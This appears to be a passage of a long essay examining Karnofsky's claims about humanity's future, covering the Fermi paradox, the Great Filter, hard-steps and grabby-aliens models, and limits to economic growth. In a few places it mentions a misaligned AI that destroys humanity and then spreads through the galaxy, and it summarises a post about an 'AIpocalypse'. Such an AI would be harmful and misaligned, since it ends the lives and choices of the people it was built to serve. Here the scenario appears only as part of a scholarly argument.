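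Step 2 holds despite this objection because it requires only that we come early. If a million quarrelling civilizations descended from Earth filled the galaxy, their expansion would still have begun around our time, just as a unified civilization's would. The objection does weaken Karnofsky's further claim that people near the beginning can choose the galaxy's values. It does less to weaken his claim that they can affect whether the galaxy is settled at all, because if humanity dies out before anyone leaves Earth, there will be no descendants to compete.

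### What slow settlement implies for this century

Someone who expects settlement in 100,000 years should accept that we are early, but need not conclude that this century is decisive. Karnofsky concedes that the conservative view gives our generation less urgency, but suggests that even a tiny effect on the world 100,000 years from now could be amplified across the galaxy.

For that to happen, the effect has to last until the ships leave, and in Karnofsky's own version of the slow timetable, many civilizations fall before then. If there were twenty collapses and each halved our time's remaining influence, about a millionth of the original influence would be left. A millionth of a galaxy's future might still be worth a great deal, but we would have little idea whether our remaining influence was good or bad.

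Extinction is the exception, because its effects don't fade. Any generation that lets humanity die out before settlement prevents everything that would have come afterwards. But people in any of the 1,000 centuries could do this, so the possibility sets this century apart only if extinction is unusually likely now.

If another argument in the comments on Karnofsky's essay is right, our time is decisive even without help from AI. One commenter doubted that non-renewable resources could last 100,000 years, and thought that humanity was in a race against the clock. Another described a "missing stair". We went from burning wood to fossil fuels and then to nuclear and renewable energy, but after a collapse, survivors might find the remaining oil and coal too deep for a society powered by wood to reach. A third replied that survivors could go from water and wind power to electricity instead, and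 that the outcome would be the same even if industrialisation took longer.

Neither side gave more than a sketch of its argument. If the missing stair is real, the slow timetable, in which many civilizations rise and fall, is impossible, because no later civilization will develop the technology if ours collapses before doing so.

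## If humanity never settles the galaxy

A collapse without recovery is one of several reasons humanity might never settle the galaxy. Karnofsky lists others when discussing the skeptical view. Space travel, or mining on other planets, may be too hard even for a civilization with another 100,000 years to work on it. People may be able to leave but not want to, or those who object may stop those who want to go. Settlements may spread but not last for billions of years. Humanity may destroy itself. Another species may fill the galaxy first, or may already have done so and be hiding from us. He also allows that everything may be a dream or a simulation, and that there may be some reason he has not thought of.

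He raises problems with three of these routes. A misaligned AI that destroyed us could build its own technology and spread through the galaxy, so extinction supports the skeptical view only if it leaves no intelligent machines behind. A rival species would have to arrive within the roughly 1.5 billion years he allows for our expansion, after none arrived in the previous 13.8 billion. Hidden aliens would have to leave the energy of every star we can see untouched, or take it without our being able to notice, even though they could use it to defend themselves against species like ours.

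The engineering obstacles are greater for people than for machines, as discussed in the previous section. MichaelStJules, commenting on Karnofsky's essay, thought cost was the most likely barrier. Large-scale settlement might always be too expensive compared with other uses of the money, and if people refused to let AIs go on their own, the ships would also have to carry food and oxygen. But a refusal would have to hold in every century, for every group with the means to go, because one group that leaves may be enough to settle the galaxy. A permanent ban would need something like a permanent government. Karnofsky thinks technology may make such a government possible, which makes a permanent ban more plausible.

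The version of the skeptical view in which galactic settlements fail to last is hardly less wild than the conservative view. If settlements filled the galaxy for ten million years and then died out, we would still live near the start of an enormous history.

Karnofsky gives all these routes together more than 50% and objects only to near-certainty. Whether the outcomes themselves are wild is a separate question.

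### Extinction without wildness

The simplest of these outcomes is a disaster that wipes out both humanity and the digital infrastructure that advanced AI would need. The commenter evelynciara raised this in August 2021 as a distinct possibility, because computer systems depend on electricity and communications and so are especially easy to break.

She used estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* puts the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and the part from AI at one in ten. That leaves one in fifteen per century from other causes, so she expected a disaster that ends both humans and AI about once every 1,500 years. She guessed that a new intelligent species would restart civilization on Earth only about once in 100,000 years. Ord's figures also cover permanent collapse short of extinction, so the rate for extinction alone should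 be somewhat lower.

Karnofsky granted in reply to her that plain extinction would not be particularly wild, although confidence in it would be. She agreed. She thought humanity would most likely have settled other star systems by the time Earth becomes uninhabitable, in about a billion years.

This concession changes what the essay's title can mean. If a "view about humanity's future" is a future that might come about, then plain extinction is a counterexample, and not every view is wild. The title can be true only if a view is a degree of belief, and then only if every degree of belief is wild for one reason or another. (Whether that leaves the essay with a false dilemma is a separate charge, taken up later.)

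Karnofsky could also have defended the title with a point from Nathan Young, who commented that it was "quite wild" that we are the only thing in the way of such a future. If humanity could have settled the galaxy but died out first, then people who could have prevented the extinction had the power to influence whether the galaxy was settled, and their time was exceptional even though no settlement followed. This defence works only if humanity could have survived and spread to other stars. Anyone who is sure that something else would have stopped us can reject it, so the case still depends on whether such certainty is reasonable.

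### How far the obstacles add up

A skeptic can be unsure about each obstacle and still confident that at least one of them will stop us. Suppose there are seven independent obstacles, each with a 30% chance of being fatal to the project. The chance of getting past all seven is

0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08,

so the skeptic gives 92% to "never" without having been confident about anything in particular. To reach 99.9% in this way, however, each of the seven would need about a 63% chance of stopping us.

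Repeated risks add up much faster. At evelynciara's rate, humanity has a 14 in 15 chance of surviving each century. That gives it about a 71% chance of surviving for 500 years, but only a (14/15)¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or roughly 1 in 10³⁰, of surviving for 100,000 years. Someone who accepts that rate and expects the technology to take 100,000 years seems justified in being almost certain that humanity will never settle the galaxy.

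This calculation assumes that the rate is known and stays constant for 100,000 years. Suppose the same person gives a 10% chance to the risk falling to almost nothing after the first 500 years, perhaps because people learn to prevent such disasters. The chance of surviving for 100,000 years is then at least 0.1 × 0.71, or about 7%, which is 28 orders of magnitude higher than before. To keep the answer near zero, the skeptic must be nearly certain that the risk will stay high, and nobody has evidence for that.

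The obstacles are also unlikely to be independent. A civilization that survives longer has more time to solve its engineering problems, and one with a few distant settlements is harder to wipe out. If overcoming one obstacle makes overcoming the others more likely, the chance of overcoming all of them is higher than the product of their separate probabilities.

Karnofsky's third step is therefore right about extreme confidence but wrong if applied to ordinary pessimism. A 90% or 95% probability that humanity never settles the galaxy is defensible. MichaelStJules said that, for making decisions, he would consider probabilities only between about 10% and 90%, though he did not call everything outside that range unreasonable. Justifying 99.9% requires a different kind of evidence, and the best candidate is that we have seen no sign of alien civilizations.

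### The Fermi paradox

In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where the aliens were. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, trace the developed form of this paradox to two later writers, Hart and Tipler. Even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in something like 100 million years, and the galaxy is about 10 billion years old. Any species that wanted to settle it has had ample time, yet we see no trace of one. Mills and colleagues distinguish this paradox from the "Great Silence", the failure of radio searches to pick up a signal. They say most searchers don't find the silence puzzling, because they have covered so little of the search space.

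A reader called Vivian stopped reading Karnofsky's essay at the phrase "currently-empty galaxy". She asked how he could know this when we have sent only two probes out of the solar system. We would not notice a civilization like ours on the other side of the galaxy. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) cites an estimate that someone could detect humanity's typical radio emissions from about 18 parsecs (59 light years) away, and sky surveys may be much less sensitive than that. But an infrared survey of 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight. Karnofsky's argument needs only the absence of settlers on that kind of scale, so it allows for life on other planets.

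Karnofsky takes the galaxy's emptiness to mean that our descendants could be the first to settle it. A skeptic can reply that if billions of stars have had billions of years and none has produced a civilization that settled it, something must stop every civilization, and it will stop ours too.

Which inference is better depends on how many others have reached our stage. Suppose K civilizations have done so, and each had a chance q of visibly settling the galaxy. The chance of an empty sky is then (1 − q)ᴷ. If K is 1,000 and q is 1%, this is about 0.004%, so anyone who knew of a thousand such civilizations and saw an empty sky could be very confident that q is tiny. If K is zero, the sky will be empty whatever q is, so its emptiness is no evidence about our own chances.

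### How likely we are to be alone

The usual tool for estimating the number of civilizations is the Drake equation:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L.

N is the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way, and R* is the yearly rate of star formation. The next factors are the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each such star, the fraction of those planets where life begins, the fraction of these where it becomes intelligent, and the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years a civilization stays detectable.

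People usually use a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg and colleagues, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argue that this habit creates most of the paradox. In their toy example, nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at each star, and all we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it contains none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if a computer repeats the calculation many times, drawing each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny. The same error appears in the survival calculation above, where the outcome is certain if we assume a fixed rate but not if we allow for doubt about the rate.

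Published values for N run from 0.0003 to 100 million. Sandberg and colleagues applied the method to the published guesses for each factor, recombining them at random. This gave a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

For its second calculation, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" sets its own ranges. Most of the uncertainty comes from the origin of life. Nobody knows how much of a young planet has suitable chemistry, and the paper treats this quantity alone as uncertain by at least 20 orders of magnitude. It centres the rate at one origin of life per habitable planet, which is generous, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The average value of N is then 27 million, but the median is 0.32. The chance that we are alone is 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. Setting every other factor to its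 most optimistic published value only lowers these chances to 41% and 32%.

None of this yet uses the fact that we see nobody. How much that fact adds depends on which observation goes into the calculation:

| Observation | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization at any of 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within 18 parsecs | 57% | 42% |
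| No civilization using a whole galaxy's energy | 66% | 54% |
| No settlers have reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Sandberg and colleagues also find that the silence should mainly lower our estimate of the factor in the equation we knew least about, the fraction of planets with life. The median for that fraction falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median lifetime of a civilization falls by a factor of two at most. They conclude that the improbable step probably lies in our past, and that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct or that interstellar travel is impossible. Karnofsky's remark that the hardest steps toward settling the galaxy are the ones our species has already taken is based on this analysis.

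Sandberg and colleagues say that their figures reflect ignorance, and a discovery about the origin of life could quickly change them. A skeptic can also question the assumption that between 1% and 100% of intelligent species become detectable. That range spans only two orders of magnitude, compared with 200 for life. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion about the past can change if the fraction turns out to be radically uncertain, and someone who suspects that settlement may be impossible is uncertain about something closely related. The last row of the table has a similar weakness, because if nobody can travel between the stars, the absence of settlers is not evidence about how many civilizations there are. The estimates then move back towards those in the first row. The paper does not show that humanity's prospects are good, but it does remove the skeptic's best evidence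 for being nearly certain that humanity will never settle the galaxy. It shows that an empty sky is unsurprising even if nothing ahead will stop us.

### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson gave the skeptic's inference its best-known form. In *The Great Filter* (1998), he reasoned that because space near us seems dead, any given piece of dead matter must have an astronomically low chance of giving rise to "expanding lasting life". He called whatever makes the chance so low the Great Filter, and asked how far along it we are. Mills and colleagues summarise his scheme as nine steps. Eight are in Earth's past, including the origins of life and of complex cells, and the ninth is an explosion of settlement across the galaxy.

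The chances of the separate steps multiply, and only the product has to be tiny. If the past steps were improbable enough to account for it, the hardest part is behind us and we may have a fair chance of going on. If they were easy, almost all the improbability lies ahead. In a message headed *Re: The Great Filter*, Hanson (1996) put humanity's chance of starting a wave of settlement in that case at 1 in 10²⁰, and recommended that people become "obsessively focused on finding and avoiding disaster scenarios." In his 1998 abstract, he concluded that evidence of aliens would be valuable but probably bad news, because the easier it was for life to reach our stage, the bleaker our future is likely to be.

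A filter ahead of us would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Sandberg and colleagues note that if 99% of civilizations destroyed themselves, this would do little to explain why we see no others, since the remaining 1% would still be enough to leave signs across the sky. Nuclear war would have to destroy nearly every civilization before it could send anything to other stars. An older species that eliminates newcomers would have to catch every one of them and stay hidden itself.

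Misaligned AI fits the role badly, for the reason Karnofsky gives: the AI could expand in its creators' place. A LessWrong user called Shmi has turned this into an argument for worrying less about AI. Shmi (2026), in *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, assumes that whatever can happen here has probably happened in countless other places. If AIs regularly destroyed their makers and went on growing, we would see stars dim or disappear. We see nothing of the kind, so Shmi concludes that some unknown limit stops growth first, possibly self-annihilation. (The automated summary on PulseAugur credits this argument to the blogger Scott Alexander, whose work the post only cites.)

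A commenter replied that we also see no civilizations that survived their AI, which by Shmi's reasoning would be a reason to fear AI. The commenter thought that neither argument was sound, and that the silence shows other star systems are less like ours than we had assumed. This seems right, because the post's argument works only if many civilizations have reached our stage, and Sandberg and colleagues show how little we know about that. Another commenter noted that astronomers have checked only a small fraction of the galaxy's stars for the waste heat of huge energy-collecting structures.

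### Hard steps

The timing of our arrival is one reason to think that the filter lies behind us. The physicist Brandon Carter observed in 1983 that humans took about 5 billion years to appear, and that the Sun's stable life is about 10 billion. He saw no reason for evolution and stellar physics to have such similar timescales. If intelligence normally evolved quickly, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it normally takes far longer than a star lasts, it will appear on very few planets, and mostly late in their star's life. Carter concluded that our evolution had depended on one or two "hard steps", each unlikely to happen in the time available. Later estimates of the number of steps are higher, partly because Earth will probably become uninhabitable long before the Sun's stable life ends.

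The chance of completing n such steps in a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. On the rare planets where all of them happen, their timings look like n points scattered at random across T. Each gap between them, including the one left at the end, therefore averages T/(n + 1), no matter how hard each step was. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) use this to estimate n in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. Earth has a window of about 5.4 billion years for complex life, of which about 1.1 billion remain. Setting 5.4/(n + 1) equal to 1.1 gives 3.9 steps. Using the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear instead gives 12.5. They take six as a cautious middle value.

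Mills and colleagues, who include a palaeontologist and a microbiologist as well as astronomers, doubt that there were any hard steps. The most popular candidates are the origins of life, of photosynthesis that produces oxygen, of complex cells, of animals and of humans. People think them improbable mainly because each seems to have happened once. Mills and colleagues offer other reasons for that:

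- Later examples may have died out without trace. The ancestors of plants acquired their photosynthetic organs from a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated the event as unique. Then they found an amoeba that had done much the same with a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three species of this kind are known, and had they lived and vanished in the distant past, we would probably never have heard of them.
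- The first species to make an innovation may have taken up all the room for it, so that later attempts failed.
- An innovation may destroy the conditions that produced it. Oxygen in the air ended the chemistry in which life began.

On their account, complex life had to wait for oxygen and other global conditions, and each stage followed fairly quickly once the conditions for it were in place. They say they have proposed a testable alternative to Carter's model, not falsified it. They also grant that the candidate steps are spaced much as his model predicts, with an average of 0.84 billion years between them and the longest gap only two or three times the shortest.

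In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson (2025) accepted that any one of the steps might have been waiting for the right conditions. But if that explained all of them, he thought only a remarkable coincidence would make the gaps so similar to one another and to the time Earth has left. His more relevant objection here is that if nothing in our past was improbable, there should be many civilizations. Mills and colleagues do predict that signs of technology will be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, yet the sky looks empty. He argued that an enormous obstacle must therefore lie between our stage and a visible, expanding civilization, and that such expansion is perhaps impossible. He complained that Mills and colleagues do not discuss this.

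Mills and colleagues could explain why searches have found nothing by supposing that a planet might get only one chance at some early development and nearly always fail. But their prediction about technology makes that unlikely. If they are right and searches keep finding nothing, a skeptic who is confident that humanity will never settle the galaxy will have much better evidence than a list of obstacles.

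Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, takes a position between the two. He accepts that the planet needed long periods to change after each innovation, and adds those delays to Carter's model. If the delays total Δ, the last of n steps should come on average at

(nT + Δ) ÷ (n + 1).

Humans appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period, which Watson takes to be 5.7 billion years. That timing suggests four hard steps if there were no delays, and two or three if there were 1.5 billion years of delay. One is the emergence of humans. Watson thinks the others were probably oxygen-producing photosynthesis and complex cells, and he doubts that the origin of life needs to be counted.

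He also describes a test based on the atmospheres of other planets. Most planets where life begins should eventually have oxygen-rich air if there were no hard steps, but astronomers should almost never find an atmosphere like ours if photosynthesis was a hard step. Since oxygen can also form without life, he suggests looking for it together with gases such as methane, which oxygen would remove from the air unless something kept replacing them. Finding that combination on other planets would count against the hard steps and make it more likely that humanity's main obstacle is still to come.

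### Grabby aliens

Hard steps may explain why we came late in Earth's history, but they make us look strangely early in the universe's history. Many small stars will shine far longer than the Sun, some for trillions of years. If six hard steps are needed, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of completing them. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless fewer than three hard steps are needed and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

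Hanson and colleagues explain why humanity appeared so early by proposing that civilizations like ours can arise only before a deadline. On their account, some civilizations, which they call "grabby", expand fast, visibly change the space they occupy, and prevent newcomers like us from arising in it. If such civilizations will soon fill the universe, then anyone who sees an empty sky must have evolved before they arrived. Others explain our early date by supposing that planets around small stars are uninhabitable, for example because of stellar flares. Hanson and colleagues reply that this explanation fails if advanced life can arise on ocean worlds, which have few of these problems.

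Their model has three numbers, and they fit each to something we can observe. The number of hard steps comes from Earth's history. The rate at which grabby civilizations appear comes from assuming that our own date is a typical time for one to originate. Their expansion speed comes from the fact that we don't see any. Slow expanders would take up large, visible regions of the sky, but the light from very fast ones would reach us only shortly before they did, so grabby civilizations must expand at about three quarters of the speed of light or faster. On these assumptions, they already hold 40 to 50% of the universe's volume, and we could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

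One way Karnofsky says humanity might never settle the galaxy is that another species gets here first. This model makes that look unlikely, because several published estimates for settling the galaxy are shorter than 200 million years. The model also makes our position a little less strange, since we would be one of many civilizations to arise at about this time, though we would still be extremely early in our own galaxy's history.

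Shmi objects that if grabby aliens had arisen anywhere in our local group of galaxies, they would almost certainly have reached us by now. That is true, but Hanson expects grabby life only about once per million galaxies, and the local group contains several dozen. William Kiely suggested to Karnofsky a variant in which the aliens are closer, inside the Milky Way, and approaching at nearly the speed of light. They would have had to set out within the last 100,000 years or so, out of billions, and Kiely agreed that this would not make our situation any less wild.

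Nobody has seen a grabby civilization, and two of the model's three numbers are estimated from little more than that fact and the date humanity appeared. The third comes from the hard-steps model, which Mills and colleagues dispute.

### Signs of intelligent life

Karnofsky would move a long way towards the skeptical view if we began to find signs of intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy, because he thinks whatever kept those species from spreading would stop us too.

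Finding simpler life would be weaker evidence that the Great Filter lies ahead of us. Mills and colleagues note that, by the logic of the Great Filter, ancient life on Mars would rule out many of the early steps as the filter and so make a filter in our future more likely. But Watson points out that bacteria may be able to travel between planets inside rocks, so Martian microbes could be related to us, and then they would not show that life starts easily. Even if they had a separate origin, photosynthesis and complex cells could still be the steps that rarely happen.

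The inference also requires that the aliens did not spread to other stars. If astronomers found a distant galaxy in which one species had surrounded most of the stars with solar collectors, they would have proof that settlement is possible.

Finding the ruins or signals of a civilization that never spread would lower our estimate of humanity's chances of settling the galaxy, because it would show that others had passed every step we have. The grabby-aliens model gives a rough idea of how much. Hanson and colleagues suppose that grabby civilizations grow out of quiet ones, which last for a million years on average. They calculate that the chance of a quiet civilization becoming grabby must be below about 1 in 10,000 for even one other quiet civilization ever to have existed in our galaxy, and below about 1 in 10 million for one to be active there now. If astronomers found one, a skeptic could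 put humanity's own chance that low without going beyond the evidence.

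## If economic growth stops or reverses

In *This Can't Go On* (2021), a later essay in the same series, Karnofsky argues that our era is exceptional whatever happens to the economy, even if humanity never leaves Earth. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for only a couple of hundred years out of several thousand years of civilization, and Karnofsky doubts that this growth can continue for another 10,000. In his terms, growth could fade out (stagnation), accelerate until it reaches some limit (explosion), or end in a catastrophe from which civilization never regains today's pace (collapse). In each case, the last few centuries are a short burst of growth in a long history.

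This version of the argument doesn't depend on space travel, so unlike the first version, it applies even to a skeptic who simply expects humanity to go extinct. If unusually fast growth makes a time special, that skeptic also lives at a special time.

### The compounding calculation

If output grows by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it increases by a factor of

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰.

Karnofsky compares this with the number of atoms in the galaxy. He takes a high estimate of the Milky Way's mass, 4.5 trillion times that of the Sun, and treats all of it as hydrogen, the lightest atom. That gives about 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms, so each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's world economy. He chose 2% growth as a fair figure for the richest countries. At 3%, which is closer to recent global growth, output would reach one of today's world economies per atom in about 5,400 years.

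The arithmetic is right, but the number of atoms is too high, because most of the galaxy's mass is dark matter, which isn't made of atoms. *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) uses a mass of 1.5 trillion Suns, of which about 6.5% is ordinary matter. That leaves roughly 1.2 × 10⁶⁸ atoms, about 1/46 of Karnofsky's estimate. With this correction, the economy would reach the limit less than 200 years sooner, since an economy growing at 2% a year becomes ten times larger every 116 years.

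Expanding into space would not sustain exponential growth for long either. Nothing travels faster than light, so the matter within reach grows at most in proportion to t³, where t is the time since expansion began. If matter is evenly spread and expansion proceeds at the speed of light, the supply grows at a rate of 3/t, which is 2% a year after 150 years and 0.1% after 3,000. Sandberg and Manheim conclude that exponential growth must eventually give way to much slower growth.

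These calculations put a limit on the amount of matter available, which limits the economy only if the value per atom is also limited. If A atoms are available and no arrangement of them is worth more than v per atom, output can never exceed A × v. Physics gives a fairly good estimate of A, but v depends on a judgment about how much people could ever value anything. In the forum discussion of *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky agreed with a commenter that his figure for economies per atom was an intuition pump, not an airtight argument.

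### Whether value needs matter

Karnofsky adapted the calculation from *Limits To Growth*, a 2009 post on Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. Hanson assumed a faster rate, with output doubling every 15 years, so that it grows by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in 10,000 years. Each atom in the galaxy would then have to support 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living, or one person with a standard of living 10¹⁴⁰ times higher.

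He was answering the economist Bryan Caplan, who had written on Econlib (2009) that "Economics is about value, not matter." Caplan expected working virtual reality within a century, and asked why growth could not then continue forever in simulations, whose inhabitants would not care whether the scenery was accurate down to the last atom.

Hanson replied by working out how such a high standard of living would affect someone's choices. Suppose a person at subsistence level values income as its square root. A guaranteed twentyfold rise is worth √20, or about 4.5, to her. A 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance of the higher standard is worth 10⁻⁶⁹ × √10¹⁴⁰, or 10. She should therefore refuse the guaranteed rise and roll 69 ten-sided dice, hoping every one comes up 1. Hanson thought no human experience could be worth that gamble, though he allowed that someone might design creatures that felt otherwise.

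In *Robin's Atoms*, Caplan imagined a universe whose only inhabitant had a virtual reality machine that made him a god, and asked why the man's standard of living was not infinitely higher than ours. Hanson responded by asking whether this man would give up half his income for an arbitrarily small chance of using the machine. If he wouldn't, he doesn't value it infinitely. I think Hanson's argument is the stronger one for human beings, but a galaxy full of digital minds is a different case.

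Karnofsky tries to allow for such cases in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as the world's annual output, that a "perfect year" consists entirely of such seconds, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person having one. Growth of 2% a year would reach this level in 9,150 years. His figure for the number of seconds in a year is ten times too high, but correcting it changes the result by only 116 years. He still thinks growth could conceivably continue, but expects that anyone who understood value well enough to create such a world would get there in a rapid burst rather than at 2% a year.

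Others doubted that anyone knows where the limit is. One commenter recalled Toby Ord's objection that even if a region of space has only finitely many possible states, we don't know how valuable the best one is. The commenter added that a digital mind with a million times the computing power of a human brain might have far more than a million times the welfare. Another thought the real limit was on information rather than atoms. The Bekenstein bound, the most information that physics allows in a region of given size and energy, is about 4 × 10¹⁰⁶ bits for the galaxy. But an economy that started with a single bit and grew by 2% a year would reach that in about 12,400 years.

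Even a much higher limit on value would not delay the end of growth by much. If each atom could support 10¹⁰⁰ of today's world economies, growth at 2% would still reach the limit in about 20,000 years. Karnofsky's figure of 10,000 years is therefore uncertain, but growth could continue for millions of years only if the value per atom were unlimited or almost unimaginably large. Sandberg and Manheim argue that value must be finite if our physics is broadly right, because physical beings can be in only finitely many states, but they grant that they cannot rule out a mistake in the physics.

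Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, is the best-known optimist about growth on shorter timescales. In his talk *Can growth continue?*, he argues that there are no natural resources, because technology turns materials into resources, and that growth ultimately comes from ideas. Everyone can use the same idea at once without using it up, and the number of possible molecules or DNA sequences is astronomical. This is a good reply to predictions that we will soon run out of copper or oil. But even if there are vastly more ideas to find, the best of them may not be far better than the ones we have.

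Energy use may limit growth before the number of atoms does. *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), a post on physicist Tom Murphy's blog Do the Math, puts the growth of American energy use at 2.9% a year since 1650. If that continued, the heat would make Earth unbearable within a few hundred years, whatever technology supplied the energy. An economy can grow for a while without using more energy, and Crawford points out in *The Unlimited Horizon, part 2* that energy use per person stopped rising in the United States and Europe in the early 1970s. But Murphy argues, as a commenter on Karnofsky's essay explained it, that this can't continue indefinitely because activities that need little energy can only make up so much of the economy.

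Crawford accepts that continued growth would eventually exhaust something on Earth, even if only its capacity to shed heat, but says that these limits are "orders of magnitude away". At 2.3% annual growth, energy use rises by one order of magnitude each century, so it would reach such limits within a few centuries. He and Karnofsky therefore disagree less about limits than about whether a few centuries is a long time.

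Karnofsky says he means "really real" growth, in whatever makes output valuable, but the historical figures measure gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what an economy produces. One commenter observed that if machines made most goods almost free, GDP could fall while everyone became better off. Another suggested that very rich people might pay enormous sums for tiny improvements. Measured growth could then continue long after real gains had nearly stopped, and Karnofsky would have to count that as stagnation.

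### Permanent stagnation

Growth may end long before it reaches any physical limit. Crawford, in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, describes a model by the economist Charles Jones in which growth depends on the number of researchers. In its standard form, the stock of ideas A grows according to

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ, with φ less than 1,

where L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The growth rate of A is then δL ÷ A^(1−φ). As ideas accumulate, the denominator rises, so the growth rate can hold steady only if the number of researchers keeps growing. Computer chips show the effect. Keeping up the usual rate of improvement took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

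Population size limits the number of researchers, and the population's growth rate peaked around 1960. Crawford cites United Nations projections in which the population levels off at perhaps eleven billion by 2100. In the UN's 2024 revision, it peaks earlier and lower, at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Researchers are now a fraction of a percent of the population, so countries can still raise that share, but not above 100%. If L stops growing in the model, the economic growth rate falls towards zero, although new ideas never stop entirely.

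Crawford does not predict this outcome. He thinks people may find new fields as old ones yield less, birth rates could recover, and AI might do the research instead. In Cold Takes' *Why it matters if ideas get harder to find*, Karnofsky is more pessimistic about a world without AI or a growing population, saying we are "probably eventually looking at stagnation".

In a stagnant future, output rises steeply for a few centuries and then stays almost flat, so only a graph of the growth rate shows a spike. If growth fades out by 2200 and humanity lasts another million years, fast growth will have occupied about four centuries out of more than 10,000. The timing would be wild in one respect, because we would live in a tiny and very unusual part of history.

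But the spike could be mostly behind us. The largest changes may have come with the industrial revolution, electricity and modern medicine, and Freddie deBoer, whose objections come in the next section, thinks progress slowed after about 1970. People alive now would then be close to an extraordinary period but have little power over what follows. The listener was originally suspicious of people who claim to live at a decisive moment, and someone who thinks the great change is nearly over doesn't claim that.

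How surprising it is to live in the spike also depends on whether we count years or people. One commenter cited estimates that more than 20% of everyone who has ever lived was born after 1650. Living in the age of growth has therefore been quite common so far, and it will become rare only if very many people are born after growth ends. Our position would be much less unusual if a collapse soon killed everyone than if stagnation lasted a million years.

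### Slow decline

Output could also shrink without any catastrophe. If the number of researchers falls by a steady percentage each year, the total amount of research still to come is finite, and in Jones's model the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling. Income per person stops rising, and total output then falls along with the population. A decline of only 0.5% a year would reduce output to less than 1% of today's level in a thousand years. Output itself would then form a spike, rising for a few centuries and falling for much longer.

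Hanson expects average income to fall, even if total output does not. In *Limits To Growth*, he puts average income today at about twenty times subsistence level, and predicts that within a million years the economy will grow more slowly than the population could. If people or uploaded minds then multiply as fast as they can, income per person will fall. Our time would be exceptionally rich, though not necessarily influential.

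A decline might not be permanent, which weakens Karnofsky's claim that ours is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time. He reasons that growth at today's rate can't last more than another 82 centuries because the economy would become too large. But as he acknowledges in a footnote, there could be more fast-growing centuries if the economy shrank in others. If civilizations keep declining and recovering for a million years, our period of rapid growth could be one of hundreds.

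### Which way growth will change, and when

Karnofsky does not think stagnation is the most likely future, because growth has sped up over the long run. He cites a curve that his colleague David Roodman fitted to past output, which reaches infinity this century if extended. Karnofsky interprets infinity here as the fastest growth possible before the economy hits its limits. Such a burst would be short, because output that doubled every year would outgrow the galaxy's supply of atoms within about 250 years, and output that doubled every month would do so within 20 years.

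The forecast depends on which part of the historical record one extends. Several thousand years of data show growth accelerating, but Crawford reports Jones's finding that growth has been fairly steady for more than a century despite a huge increase in research. Growth has slowed since 1970. Vinding adds in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that many technologies are already near the physical limits of their efficiency.

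One commenter questioned whether the underlying process had accelerated at all, suggesting that production above subsistence may always have grown at a constant rate but was too small to notice until recently. That rate can't have been 2% a year. World output is now about $100 trillion, so at 2% growth the surplus a thousand years ago would have been about $250,000, hardly enough to build one cathedral. The commenter also suggested that earlier societies grew quickly in peacetime and then lost their gains to invasion or plague. This is more plausible. It would make our era unusual for avoiding disasters, but it wouldn't be a reason to expect growth to speed up.

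Karnofsky compares our situation to sitting in a plane that is speeding down a runway and can't do so for much longer. Passengers on a plane that has just landed are also moving very fast with little runway left. They can tell they aren't taking off because they feel the plane braking, but they couldn't tell from the length of the runway.

Another commenter complained that Karnofsky predicts the economy will get bigger, get smaller, stay the same or do something else, which covers almost everything. That is a little unfair, because he does rule out steady growth for 10,000 years. Suppose someone had given steady growth a 70% chance, stagnation 20%, and collapse and explosion 5% each. Ruling out steady growth raises stagnation to about 67%, and collapse and explosion to about 17% each. Explosion is still only a quarter as likely as stagnation, because the limit on steady growth fits all three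 remaining futures equally well. Spread evenly over the 10,000 years, that 17% gives an explosion less than a 0.2% chance of starting in any particular century.

Some readers told Karnofsky to call them in a few thousand years. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he answers that he tries to look at history as an observer billions of years old would, for whom today's growth has only just begun. To such an observer, 8,200 years is a moment, as 100,000 years was on Karnofsky's chart of the galaxy. But a person deciding what to do this century needs to know whether growth will change in 50 years or 5,000, and the 8,200-year limit on growth allows both.

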